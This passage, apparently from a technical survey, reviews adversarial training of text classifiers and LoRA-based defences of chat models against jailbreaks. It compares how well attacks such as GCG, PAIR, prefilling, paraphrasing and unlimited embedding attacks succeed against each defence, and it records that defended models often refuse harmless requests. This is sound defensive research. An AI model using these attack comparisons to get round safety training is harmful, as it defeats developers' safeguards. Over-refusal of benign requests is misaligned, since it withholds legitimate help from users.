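Accuracy under such an attack can be too high for that reason, but it can also be too low if the attack changes the meaning of the text. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, analysed four word-substitution methods for attacking BERT, a widely used language model, and concluded that 96% to 99% of the resulting attacks did not preserve the meaning. In a small study by Raman and colleagues, people answered 85% of the original yes-or-no questions correctly, but only 74% after TextFooler had changed the text. Some of the model's apparent errors may therefore be reasonable answers to the changed question.

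### Perturbed embeddings and attacked sentences

A language model first turns each word or word piece (token) into a vector called an embedding. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, applied the perturbation there. If $s$ contains all the embeddings of a text, they add

$$r=-\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad g=\nabla_s\log p(y\mid s)$$

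and train the model to predict the correct label $y$ from $s+r$ as well. They also normalise the embeddings, because the model could otherwise make $r$ negligible by making the embeddings very large.

Miyato and colleagues intended this to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not to defend against attacks. They pointed out that a perturbed embedding matches no word and that an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer. On film reviews, a variant that needs no labels lowered the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%.

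Later work uses the same perturbations for defence. *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024) calls this continuous adversarial training, as opposed to discrete adversarial training, which runs an attack and trains on the sentences it finds.

A classifier that is robust to small embedding changes can still be fooled by word substitutions. Suppose that the correct class leads by $w\cdot v$, where $v$ is the embedding of one word and $w$ has length 1. If the lead is 1, no perturbation of length 0.5 can change the prediction. But a synonym whose embedding lies 3 units away, in the direction opposite to $w$, changes the lead to −2. *SemRoDe* (2024) describes real substitutions as large shifts that differ for each pair of words, and the usual training perturbation of 0.5 as small by comparison.

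A model can also withstand every synonym substitution but be fooled by other perturbations in embedding space. With a lead of 0.3, for example, a perturbation of length 0.5 can fool the model, but no substitution will if every synonym still gives a positive lead. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) makes this point about guarantees that cover the whole embedding space.

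Misspellings cause a further problem because they can change the number of tokens. Deleting a letter from "card" can split one token into two, and no vector added to the original embeddings can represent that. In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) trained LoRA on 1,000 word pairs labelled by how the words are related. With one character deleted at test time, accuracy was 60.67% after ordinary training and 60.84% after training on perturbed embeddings. It rose to 65.14% when part of each training batch contained real character edits chosen using the gradient.

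Discrete training, however, covers only the edits its attack finds. *SemRoDe* compared the substitutions that attacks generate from four sources of similar words, and no two sources shared more than 10.4% of their substitutions.

### Robust prefix-tuning

In *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification*, Yang and Liu (2022) compared soft prompts with full fine-tuning on GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters). Their prefix has ten trained positions at every layer, and the frozen model classifies a text by generating a label word. For adversarial training, they ran ten PGD steps on the embeddings.

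The table gives accuracy (%) on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. PWWS replaces words, VIPER replaces characters with similar-looking ones, and TextBugger changes both words and characters. The last column gives accuracy when three trigger words are placed before every sentence.

| Method | Clean | PWWS | VIPER | TextBugger | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
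| Full fine-tuning, clean | 93.68 | 24.77 | 4.61 | 17.74 | 23.89 |
| Prefix, clean | 92.48 | 16.64 | 1.92 | 8.84 | 5.05 |
| Full fine-tuning, adversarial | 93.63 | 48.38 | 33.44 | 44.59 | 14.17 |
| Prefix, adversarial | 93.74 | 30.53 | 8.18 | 27.51 | 8.95 |
| Prefix, clean, adjusted at test time | 92.59 | 50.36 | 44.65 | 46.68 | 85.72 |
| Prefix, adversarial, adjusted at test time | 93.79 | 57.55 | 43.60 | 57.17 | 91.05 |

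Adversarial training made the prefix more robust to every attack, but full adversarial fine-tuning was 17.9 points better under PWWS and 25.3 points better under VIPER. The PWWS gap is close to the 16 to 17 points that Eskandar and colleagues found for prompt tokens in vision transformers. Neither method did well in absolute terms, since random guessing on SST-2, which has two classes, would give about 50% accuracy under any attack.

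The prefix's performance depended heavily on the choice of loss. When Yang and Liu instead used a loss like TRADES, clean accuracy stayed at 0% for at least 15 epochs. Accuracy can fall that far below random guessing among the labels because the model has to pick the label word from its whole vocabulary.

Another experiment used discrete training on sentences attacked with PWWS. As training increased from 20 to 100 epochs, accuracy under PWWS rose from 48.11% to 56.62%, but accuracy under VIPER fell from 42.12% to 23.01%. The prefix seems to have overfitted to one kind of attack.

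Their own method, robust prefix-tuning, adjusts the prefix at test time:

1. Run the training sentences through the model and record the activations at the position where it generates the label, keeping only correctly classified sentences.
2. For each of the bottom three layers, use principal component analysis to find a subspace that captures most of the variation in these activations.
3. For each batch of test sentences, add a second prefix $P'$ to the first and train it for five or ten steps to bring the activations closer to the subspace.

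The loss in the third step needs no labels:

$$\min_{P'}\sum_{j}\|H_j(I-Q_j)\|_2$$

Here $H_j$ holds the batch's activations in layer $j$, and $Q_j$ projects them onto the subspace, so the loss measures only the part of the activations outside that subspace. The language model and the original prefix stay frozen.

The last two rows of the table show large gains, especially against triggers, but with the clean-trained prefix, accuracy under PWWS is still no better than guessing. Gains were smaller on SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, with accuracy under PWWS rising from 25.51% to 34.68%. The result for triggers depends partly on processing several attacked sentences together. When each SST-2 sentence was its own batch, accuracy with the clean-trained prefix fell from 85.72% to 73.09%.

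An attacker who knows about the adjustment can search for activations that lie inside the subspace but still produce the wrong label, because the subspace comes from correctly classified sentences of all classes. A proper test would retrain $P'$ for every candidate sentence during the search. Yang and Liu describe their method as correcting inputs that an attacker has already perturbed, which is a weaker setting if the search did not include $P'$. The gains therefore need the same scrutiny as those of test-time defences for images.

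### Mixing a clean and an adversarial adapter

Nguyen and Le (2024), in *Adapters Mixup*, choose between modules at test time instead of training new ones. They train one adapter on clean sentences and another on attacked ones, and leave the language model frozen. They then mix the adapters' weights much as Rebuffi and colleagues mixed tokens, with a share $\beta$ for the clean adapter and $1-\beta$ for the adversarial one, but they compute a new $\beta$ for each input. It depends on the entropy $H$ of the predictions, which is high when the model is unsure. For the clean adapter, the method computes

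$$\frac{H_{\max}-H(x)}{H_{\max}-H_{\min}}$$

where the two extremes come from 100 clean training sentences. If they are 0.02 and 0.52, a sentence with entropy 0.12 gets a value of 0.8. A similar calculation with the adversarial adapter gives a second value, and $\beta$ is the average of the two.

The experiments used BERT and the related model RoBERTa on five GLUE tasks, with four word-based and two character-based attacks. The table shows RoBERTa's average accuracy on clean sentences and under word-based attacks of the kind used in training.

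| Method | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean sentences | 91.7% | 49.7% |
| Trained on attacked sentences | 55.7% | 69.8% |
| Trained on both | 89.8% | 65.6% |
| Two full models, averaged | 77.1% | 59.8% |
| Two adapters, averaged | 90.6% | 66.7% |
| Two adapters, mixed for each input | 91.6% | 71.4% |

Averaging worked much better for adapters than for full models, in line with Rebuffi and colleagues' results for images, but it became less reliable as more modules were averaged. When Nguyen and Le combined adapters for three word-based attacks and tested them on other attacks, a fixed average fell to 76.4% accuracy on clean text and 59.8% under attack. Adjusting the mix for each input kept accuracy at 91.6% and 69.1%. BERT gained less from per-input mixing, with 66.4% accuracy under known word-based attacks, compared with 64.6% for a fixed average.

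The method relies on the clean adapter having low confidence on attacked sentences. Greedy attacks often stop as soon as the prediction changes, which tends to leave the model's confidence low. An attacker who continued until the clean adapter was confidently wrong would raise $\beta$ and give that adapter more influence. Nguyen and Le assume that attackers can query the model but not see its weights, and such attackers could still search for confident errors. Even against attacks that did not try to raise $\beta$, a threshold on $\beta$ missed a quarter of the attacked sentences when Nguyen and Le used it for detection.

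### Adversarial training with little data

Cohen and colleagues use adversarial training mainly to help small modules learn from few examples. After three epochs of ordinary training, each step moves every coordinate of the embeddings by $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$ in the direction that raises the loss, then updates only the small module. They tested the method with the language model DeBERTa-v3, using a small part of the training data from Banking77, a set of customer questions to a bank in 77 categories. The table shows how many percentage points adversarial training added. For the noisy tests, they replaced, deleted or swapped words.

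| Trained part | Gain on clean text | Average gain on noisy text |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 23.6 | 18.2 |
| Bias terms | 16.0 | 11.8 |
| Adapters | 13.3 | 8.5 |
| All weights | 1.3 | 0.7 |

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a small set of parameters makes the adversarial signal more focused, while full fine-tuning overfits to it. But they report only accuracy gains for this comparison, not the accuracies themselves, and full fine-tuning may have gained less because it had less room to improve. Their results with BERT fit the second explanation. With 5% of the Banking77 data, adversarial training raised LoRA's clean accuracy from 36.29% to 43.30%, but with all the data it rose only from 91.56% to 91.77%.

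Every method in the table also gained more on clean text than on noisy text, so much of the benefit probably came from a better classifier overall. The noise was random, and no attacker searched for the most harmful edit, so these gains are not gains in robust accuracy. The perturbation size also has to be chosen carefully, because with 1,000 training questions, accuracy fell from 72.86% at $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$ to 63.03% at $10^{-3}$ and 4.41% at $10^{-2}$.

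### A prompt template instead of a new head

Developers usually build a text classifier by adding a head with random weights to a pretrained model and fine-tuning everything. Raman and colleagues found that the head makes the model more fragile. They instead add a template to the input, such as "The answer is" followed by a blank, and the model fills the blank with a word that stands for a class. Training still updates all the weights. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler attacks, where "adversarial" means one-step training on perturbed embeddings.

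| Dataset | New head | New head, adversarial | Templates | Templates, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 40.2% | 44.0% | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| AG News (news topics) | 42.9% | 47.7% | 51.5% | 62.7% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 28.2% | 39.0% | 42.9% | 52.2% |

Templates without adversarial training beat the adversarially trained model with a new head on all three datasets, and their clean accuracy was about the same or slightly higher.

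On BoolQ, removing one large random layer from the head raised accuracy under TextFooler from 28.2% to 37.4%, and training the final layer before the rest of the model raised it to 37.5%. A single template reached 35.9%, so avoiding the random layer accounts for its whole gain over 28.2%. Averaging the scores from four templates added another seven points. The templates' wording hardly mattered, since one with the unrelated words "Ruby emerald" reached 36.8%.

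Raman and colleagues also attribute the templates' advantage to the similarity between filling in a blank and the model's pretraining task. As evidence, they show that templates have no advantage in a model without pretraining, but this is ambiguous because such a model also has no pretrained features for a random head to damage. On AG News, one template did one to two points better than the variants with a less harmful head, so any separate effect of similarity to the pretraining task looks small.

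These findings come from templates made of fixed words and probably do not extend to tuned soft prompts. A random head causes damage by changing the pretrained layers during fine-tuning, but soft prompt tuning keeps those layers frozen. Yang and Liu's clean-trained prefix also works without a new head, yet it kept only 16.64% accuracy under PWWS, so its fragility must come from the frozen model or the prefix itself.

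Adapters and LoRA differ because they change the features while a new head is learning, so training the head first, or replacing it with a template, might make them more robust. Hua and colleagues found that a pretrained head made vision transformers more robust, but only when the backbone was already robust.

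## Low-rank adversarial training of language models against jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a chat model produce harmful content its developers trained it to refuse. Unlike a classifier, a chat model could be made perfectly robust by having it refuse every request, but it would then be useless. Several defences train LoRA updates against small perturbations inside the model instead of against real jailbreaks. Only a few GPU-hours of this training greatly reduced the success of some attacks. But when other researchers tried several attacks on each request, most of the defended models still failed, and many also refused harmless requests.

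### Attack success rate

Research on jailbreaks usually reports the attack success rate, for which lower is better. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for a harmful behaviour $b$, such as writing malware. An attack produces $N$ test prompts $x_i$, the model $f$ answers each one, and a classifier $c$ returns 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}c\big(f(x_i),b\big)$$

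HarmBench contains 510 behaviours, 400 of which involve only text. Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 attacks on 33 models and defences and found that no attack or defence worked well everywhere. They also found that the length of the model's answers alone could change the measured success rate by up to 30%, so they fixed the length at 512 tokens.

Attacks on language models take a lot of computation, so the main tests of two of the defences below use only 40 HarmBench requests. Each request counts for 2.5 percentage points, so small differences in the results mean little.

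### Why searching for text is expensive

Mazeika and colleagues also introduced R2D2, which trains a model on adversarial text from GCG, an automated attack that searches over individual tokens. This search has to run the model on a great many candidates.

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes for each adversarial example in R2D2. Its method perturbs the token embeddings instead, much as earlier work on text classifiers did. PGD can follow the gradient directly in this continuous space, so ten steps take ten forward and ten backward passes. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) also gives lower computation as the reason for replacing jailbreak prompts with perturbed embeddings.

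Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that a whole training run takes about 165.6 million passes with R2D2 and 234,000 with their main method, a ratio of 708. The saving in GPU time is much smaller. *MixAT* (2025) reports that R2D2 took 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs and the continuous method took 6 hours 40 minutes on two, a ratio of about ten in GPU-hours. The runs differ in batch size and number of steps, and a count of passes doesn't reflect how efficiently a GPU processes them in parallel.

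### The training objective

Training needs harmful requests $x$, each with a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat y$, as well as ordinary requests $u$ with good answers $v$. If $p$ is the probability that the model with weights $W_0+BA$ assigns to an answer, the LoRA matrices minimise

$$\min_{A,B}\;\mathbb E\big[-\log p(y\mid x+\delta^*)+\log p(\hat y\mid x+\delta^*)\big]-\mathbb E\big[\log p(v\mid u)\big]$$

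where the attack is

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon}\log p(\hat y\mid x+\delta)$$

The first term rewards the refusal, the second penalises the harmful answer, and the third preserves ordinary behaviour. The notation $x+\delta$ means that the attacker adds a vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token $i$. In latent adversarial training, the attacker instead adds the vectors to the activations at chosen layers.

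This attacker only makes one particular harmful answer more likely, whereas the attacker in Mądry and colleagues' formulation maximises the defender's whole loss. The model can easily satisfy the first two terms by refusing everything, so only the third discourages over-refusal. If the ordinary requests look very different from the harmful ones, the model can satisfy all three terms by refusing anything phrased like a harmful training request.

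The second term has no minimum, because $\log p$ keeps falling as $p$ approaches zero. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it tended to dominate training and made models refuse harmless requests, so they added a cutoff. An alternative is $-\log(1-p)$, whose slope with respect to $\log p$ is $p/(1-p)$. At $p=0.01$ the slope is about 0.01, rather than the original term's constant 1, so the alternative has little effect on training once the harmful answer is unlikely. Xhonneux and colleagues could not find settings that made a model both robust and useful with this version, but targeted latent adversarial training uses it successfully.

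### Continuous adversarial training

Xhonneux and colleagues' main method, CAT, stores the frozen model in 4-bit precision to save memory and trains LoRA adapters on all its linear layers. In the 7-billion-parameter models, each token's perturbation is limited to 5% to 7.5% of the length of an average embedding. In training, the refusal is always the same short apology, and seven of every eight examples are ordinary conversations.

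A second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the trained model under attack with the original model $p_0$ without an attack:

$$\Big(h-\frac1{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{p(y\mid x+\delta^*)}{p_0(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{p(\hat y\mid x+\delta^*)}{p_0(\hat y\mid x)}$$

With $\beta=0.25$, the target for $h$ is 2. Training therefore pushes the odds of the refusal over the harmful answer toward $e^2\approx7.4$ times their value in the original model, but not beyond.

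The table shows success rates before and after training for GCG and PAIR, an attack that works with whole sentences. The last column is the share of 40 harmless requests, phrased as commands like those in HarmBench, that the model answered.

| Model and method | GCG | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 70% → 17.5% | 27.5% → 12.5% | 100% → 100% |
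| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% | 97.5% → 65% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 40% → 0% | 97.5% → 90% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 75% → 5% | 87.5% → 10% | 100% → 99% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 42.5% → 5% | 0% → 0% | 97.5% → 95% |

Robustness to small embedding changes carried over well to GCG attacks, but less reliably to PAIR attacks. GCG had a 0% success rate against a Zephyr model trained with R2D2, but the model answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests and refused even "Tell me a story".

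Standard benchmarks can miss unnecessary refusals because they often omit the chat template, the formatting that marks a conversation. When Xhonneux and colleagues added it to 5,700 exam questions, the R2D2 model refused 308 and the Zephyr model trained with CAT refused 217, while the original Zephyr refused none.

Training against attacks was essential, since the CAPO loss without perturbations changed GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points in either direction on the two models tested. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under continuous attacks and the loss under GCG. The *p*-value of 0.0075 implies that this correlation is based on only four models, all versions of Gemma, so it is weak evidence that one attack can substitute for the other.

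An embedding attack with no size limit broke all their models, as it should when gradients are sound.

### Targeted latent adversarial training

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) also perturb the model's internal activations in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. They expect activations to represent concepts more abstractly than embeddings do, so training against activation attacks might remove a harmful capability instead of just hiding it. Their results on jailbreaks do not test this explanation directly.

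In the jailbreak experiments, the attacker perturbs layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, with a separate size limit for each layer, and only at the tokens of the request. The attack is targeted, meaning it makes a harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. Training against an untargeted version, which only made the refusal less likely, gave much worse protection against GCG and against prefilling attacks, which supply the start of the model's answer.

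The table shows success rates for Llama-3-8B. Refusal training uses the same kind of loss without perturbations, and the last column adds attacks on both embeddings and activations.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

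Refusal training alone accounted for most of the improvement on three of the four attacks. Adding the attacks to training reduced their success rates further, but took nine times as many passes through the model. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, while the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests.

The low success rates are partly due to a strict automated grader. With HarmBench's grader, PAIR succeeded against the original model 54.0% of the time instead of 8.9%, and GCG 59.6% instead of 19.7%. The methods ranked similarly under both graders, but the absolute figures are not comparable with those for CAT.

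On Llama-2, the method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 and about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. It is less clear whether these results apply to small updates, because Sheshadri and colleagues specify rank-64 LoRA for some experiments on removing knowledge from a model, but not for the jailbreak experiments.

### Mixing text and continuous attacks

A small perturbation of a request's embeddings cannot represent a rewritten request with a different number of tokens. MixAT addresses this by generating a paraphrase of the harmful request and then perturbing the paraphrase's embeddings. If $\mathcal R(x)$ is the set of paraphrases, the attacker can use any point in

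$$\{x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in\mathcal R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\}$$

By default, half the training batches use paraphrases and half use the original requests. As in CAT, the frozen model has 4-bit weights and training updates LoRA matrices.

The results for Zephyr-7B show why the mixture helps. Training on paraphrases alone cut the success rate of PAP, a paraphrasing attack, from 87.5% to 2.5%, but left GCG at 55%. CAT had the opposite weakness, with 40% for PAP and 5% for GCG. MixAT reached 0% for PAP and 12.5% for GCG. Training on both kinds of attack without combining them in one example left the model somewhat more vulnerable overall than MixAT did.

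Adding real GCG text to the mix improved robustness but increased training time on one H200 GPU from about 2 to 16 hours, even though only 10% of the training samples used GCG text and a shortened search produced them. The estimated cost for Zephyr was $11 for MixAT, $80 for MixAT with GCG text, $20 for CAT and $192 for R2D2.

The training attacks also had to target the current model. Generating them all in advance on the original model raised the share of requests on which at least one test attack succeeded from 15% to 25% for Zephyr and from 25% to 55% for Llama-3-8B. Prompt tokens in vision transformers had failed far more severely when Eskandar and colleagues trained them against the wrong model.

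A LoRA defence can also be adjusted after training by setting the layer's weights to $W_0+\lambda BA$, where $\lambda=0$ restores the original model and $\lambda=1$ gives the trained one. In *MixAT*, attacks became less successful as $\lambda$ rose, but values above 1 caused significant over-refusal. Values between 0.5 and 1 kept good robustness with little loss of usefulness. Rebuffi and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they mixed clean and robust tokens in an image classifier.

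### How the defences fared against several attacks

If different attacks succeed on different requests, a defence may stop each attack on most requests and still fail against at least one attack on nearly every request. MixAT therefore counts a request as broken if any of seven tests succeeds, including the plain request. AutoAttack treats images the same way.

The table gives this worst-case success rate for the paper's method and for earlier defences. The "answered" columns give the share of 250 harmless requests that each model answered. These requests come from XSTest, a test for over-refusal.

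| Defence | Zephyr-7B, worst case | Zephyr-7B, answered | Llama-3-8B, worst case | Llama-3-8B, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.8% | 90% | 98.0% |
| R2D2 | 77.5% | 33.6% | – | – |
| CAT | 70% | 50.8% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 52.5% | 38.4% | 40% | 63.6% |
| MixAT | 15% | 74.0% | 25% | 40.0% |
| MixAT with GCG text | 7.5% | 56.4% | 15% | 47.6% |

CAT looks much weaker here than in its original evaluation. On Llama-3, it lowered the worst-case rate by only 7.5 points, and the model began refusing half of the harmless requests. Latent adversarial training did better on Llama-3, but the released model refused over a third of the XSTest requests, which the original compliance test had not detected. For Zephyr, the researchers had to train the latent method themselves. Another version of it answered 93.2% of the harmless requests but had a worst-case rate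 of 97.5%.

Two defences that train a fixed prompt instead of weights were also weak on Llama-3, with worst-case rates of 100% and 72.5%.

MixAT was clearly the most robust method, but its advantage in usefulness is doubtful. On Llama-3, the model trained with MixAT answered fewer harmless requests than those trained with CAT or latent adversarial training. On Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model, MixAT reduced the worst-case attack success rate from 100% to 7.5%, but it also reduced the share of XSTest requests answered from 98.8% to 47.2%. On Mistral-7B, the worst-case rate was still 52.5% after MixAT.

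Chance affects these figures considerably. In three tests of the same CAT model, PAIR succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of the requests. Three Zephyr models trained separately with MixAT answered between 62.8% and 88.4% of the XSTest requests. A worst-case rate of 15% on 40 requests has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 29%. The large gap between MixAT and CAT is probably real, since it also appeared in a test with 240 requests. In that test, at least one attack other than GCG succeeded on 6.7% of the requests for MixAT and 56.2% for CAT.

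Part of the measured robustness may depend on low precision. When the researchers trained and tested Zephyr without 4-bit weights, the worst-case attack success rate rose from 15% to 22.5% for MixAT and from 67.5% to 90% for their own CAT model. Higher sampling temperatures, which make the model's answers more random, barely changed the average attack success rate but raised the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten attempts.

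### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) trains with LoRA but doesn't run an attack during training. One loss pushes the activations for harmful text away from their original direction, and another keeps the activations for ordinary text close to the original. This is meant to interrupt harmful output regardless of the prompt. Skipping the attacks saves computation, but it also means that training includes no search for inputs that might get around the changed activations.

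Circuit breakers have a trade-off similar to that of adversarial training. Leaving out the examples that preserve the model's existing refusals made the model more robust but less capable. Measurements confirmed that circuit breakers moved the model's activations as intended.

The paper also claimed high robustness to embedding attacks with no size limit, a warning sign of gradient obfuscation. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made a few simple changes to the attack and reached a 100% success rate.

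This finding refutes the claim about embedding attacks, but it does not show that circuit breakers fail against ordinary jailbreaks, because someone who can only type text cannot choose arbitrary embeddings. It also does not show that circuit breakers are worse than CAT, since unlimited embedding attacks broke the CAT models too. Embedding attacks are most relevant to models whose weights anyone can download.

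### Training even fewer parameters than LoRA

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, combine latent adversarial training with representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which leaves every weight frozen and edits the activations at a chosen layer. Their method, LAT-ReFT, replaces a token's activation vector $h$ with

$$h+R^\top(Wh+b-Rh)$$

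where $R$ has $r$ orthonormal rows. The edit can change $h$ only within the $r$ directions that these rows span, so any part of a perturbation outside them passes through the layer unchanged. With $r=64$ and Llama-3.1-8B's width of 4,096, the module can correct 64 directions and has about 524,000 parameters.

The attacker can also get around an edit that covers too few tokens. He et al. prove that correcting only the last token is generally not enough, because attention in the next layer brings in perturbations from earlier tokens. On Pythia-1.4B, GCG's success rate was 61% when the module edited one token and 26% when it edited the last 20. Placing the module in a very late layer also worked badly.

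One method reduces the compute needed for the inner attack by running it on a copy of the model without 25% of its MLP neurons. The copy keeps the neurons with the largest products of activation and gradient. Removing 25% of the neurons raised GCG's success rate on Pythia from 26% to 33%, while removing half raised it to 89%.

He and colleagues tested the method on text classifiers, not on jailbreaks. An attack succeeds if it changes a correct label. The table shows GCG's success rates on film reviews.

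| Method | Share of parameters trained | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| R2D2 | 100% | 58% | 35% | 19% |
| Latent adversarial training | 100% | 2% | 10% | 14% |
| CAT with LoRA | 0.56% to 0.96% | 8% | 35% | 19% |
| LAT-ReFT | 0.0066% to 0.0203% | 15% | 26% | 33% |

LAT-ReFT was 13 to 19 points worse than full latent adversarial training, but it did better on two other tasks with Pythia. On spam detection, GCG succeeded against LAT-ReFT 8% of the time, compared with 29% for full training. On password matching, it succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 88%, though R2D2 was best on this task, at 4%. GCG ran for only ten rounds, while the tests in *MixAT* used 500, so a longer attack might lower the apparent robustness of all these methods.

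Estimated computation per training step was 29.6% lower on average than for full latent adversarial training. Peak memory fell by 56.6% on Pythia, from 25.4 to 11.0 GB, and by 73.8% on Qwen, from 56.4 to 14.8 GB. Measured time fell less, by 31.8% on Pythia and 12.7% on Qwen. CAT also trains few parameters but used 25.3 GB on Pythia and 51.2 GB on Qwen, so training few parameters does not guarantee a large memory saving.

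### Does low rank reduce robustness?

These experiments show that LoRA can make a language model more robust, but not how much a full update would add. The closest comparison is from He and colleagues, who report that LoRA-based CAT does 5 to 25 points worse than full latent adversarial training under GCG. But the two methods also perturb different parts of the model, and only the CAT runs use a 4-bit backbone, so any of these differences could explain the gap.

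R2D2 is also a poor basis for comparing full and LoRA updates. Its fully updated Zephyr model had a higher worst-case attack success rate than the models trained with LoRA-based CAT or MixAT, but R2D2 trained on a different kind of attack and started from a different version of the model. The result shows that a full update does not guarantee robustness when the training attacks are too narrow.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-2 to forget the Harry Potter books. When they switched to rank-64 LoRA, the model's familiarity score after being given a summary of the series was 0.119, compared with 0.039 in the main experiment (lower is better). They also changed the shape of the allowed perturbations at the same time, so LoRA may not explain the difference.

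A fair test would compare LoRA with full fine-tuning using the same starting model, attacks, data and numerical precision, and would tune the learning rate separately for each. It would also compare attack success at the same over-refusal rate, because either method could look more robust simply by refusing more requests.

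## What is saved in parameters, memory and time

Parameter-efficient adversarial fine-tuning saves a lot of storage, a varying amount of memory, and often little or no time. LoRA at rank 32 trains 5.5% as many parameters as full adversarial fine-tuning of ViT-B, and reduces the storage needed for each new task in the same proportion. Peak training memory fell by only 6% in one measurement. Training time fell by 27% in one paper and rose by 46% in another.

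### Storage for many tasks

A 32-bit parameter takes 4 bytes. If the backbone has $N$ parameters and each task trains $P$ of its own, storing $n$ tasks takes $4nN$ bytes with full copies and $4(N+nP)$ bytes with one shared backbone.

ViT-B has 85.15 million parameters, so one copy takes 341 MB and a hundred copies take 34.1 GB. A rank-32 LoRA module takes 18.9 MB, so a hundred modules and the backbone take 2.2 GB, about one-fifteenth as much. LoRA saves no space for a single task, because the backbone and one module take slightly more space than one fine-tuned copy. The prompts, patch embedding and head that Eskandar and colleagues train take 3.3 MB per task, or 0.67 GB for a hundred tasks and the backbone.

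A sparse update must also record which weights it changed. The 3.1 million weights that Wang and colleagues train take 12.4 MB. Storing their positions as a plain list of 32-bit numbers doubles this to 24.8 MB, which is more than the LoRA module takes. A compressed list would be much smaller.

### Where the memory goes during training

Training memory holds the weights, their gradients, the optimiser's state and the activations (the intermediate values of the forward pass). The Adam optimiser keeps two running averages for each trained parameter. In 32-bit precision, a trained parameter therefore takes 16 bytes and a frozen one takes 4.

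The table applies this to ViT-B with rank-32 LoRA and to a 7-billion-parameter language model. The language model figures follow a calculation in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), which assumes 70 million LoRA parameters.

| Part | ViT-B, all weights | ViT-B, LoRA | 7 billion, all weights | 7 billion, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.34 GB | 0.36 GB | 28 GB | 28.3 GB |
| Gradients | 0.34 GB | 0.02 GB | 28 GB | 0.3 GB |
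| Adam state | 0.68 GB | 0.04 GB | 56 GB | 0.6 GB |
| Total without activations | 1.36 GB | 0.42 GB | 112 GB | 29.1 GB |

Storing the frozen weights in 16-bit precision lowers the last total to 15.1 GB. LoRA can make it possible to train the language model on one GPU, since large data-centre GPUs such as the A100 have 80 GB of memory. Someone with eight GPUs can instead split the 112 GB into 14 GB each.

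The program must still store activations to compute gradients. If a layer receives the input $x$ and $\bar y$ is the gradient of the loss at its output, the gradient for LoRA's matrix $A$ is $(B^\top\bar y)\,x^\top$, so the program has to keep $x$, just as in full fine-tuning. Even in a layer with no trained part, it must keep the inputs of nonlinear steps, such as the softmax in attention, to pass the gradient back to the pixels. The number of attack steps hardly affects peak memory, because the program can discard one step's activations before it starts the next.

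Wang and colleagues note that the parameter count of a transformer of width $d$ and depth $L$ grows as $d^2L$. Activation memory grows as $BTdL$, where $B$ is the batch size and $T$ the number of tokens per image. The ratio of parameter count to activation memory is proportional to $d/(BT)$, so the relative saving from a small update grows with model width and shrinks as the batch grows.

The memory saving can be small for ViT-B. In the SAFT paper's measurements on CIFAR-10, peak memory was 6.55 GiB for full fine-tuning, 6.13 GiB for LoRA and 5.58 GiB for SAFT, a sparse update method. The optimiser stored one value per parameter instead of Adam's two, so weights, gradients and optimiser state took only about 0.95 GiB in full fine-tuning. Most of the remaining 5.6 GiB was probably activations.

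By this accounting, removing all gradients and optimiser state would save 0.63 GiB. LoRA's saving of 0.42 GiB is plausible, but SAFT saved 0.97 GiB, so some of its advantage probably comes from other details of the training code, such as temporary buffers.

Wang and colleagues call this the least favourable case for their method because the batch was large, but the images were small, at 65 tokens each. At the same batch size, 224-pixel images would need about three times as much activation memory, and the relative saving would be even smaller.

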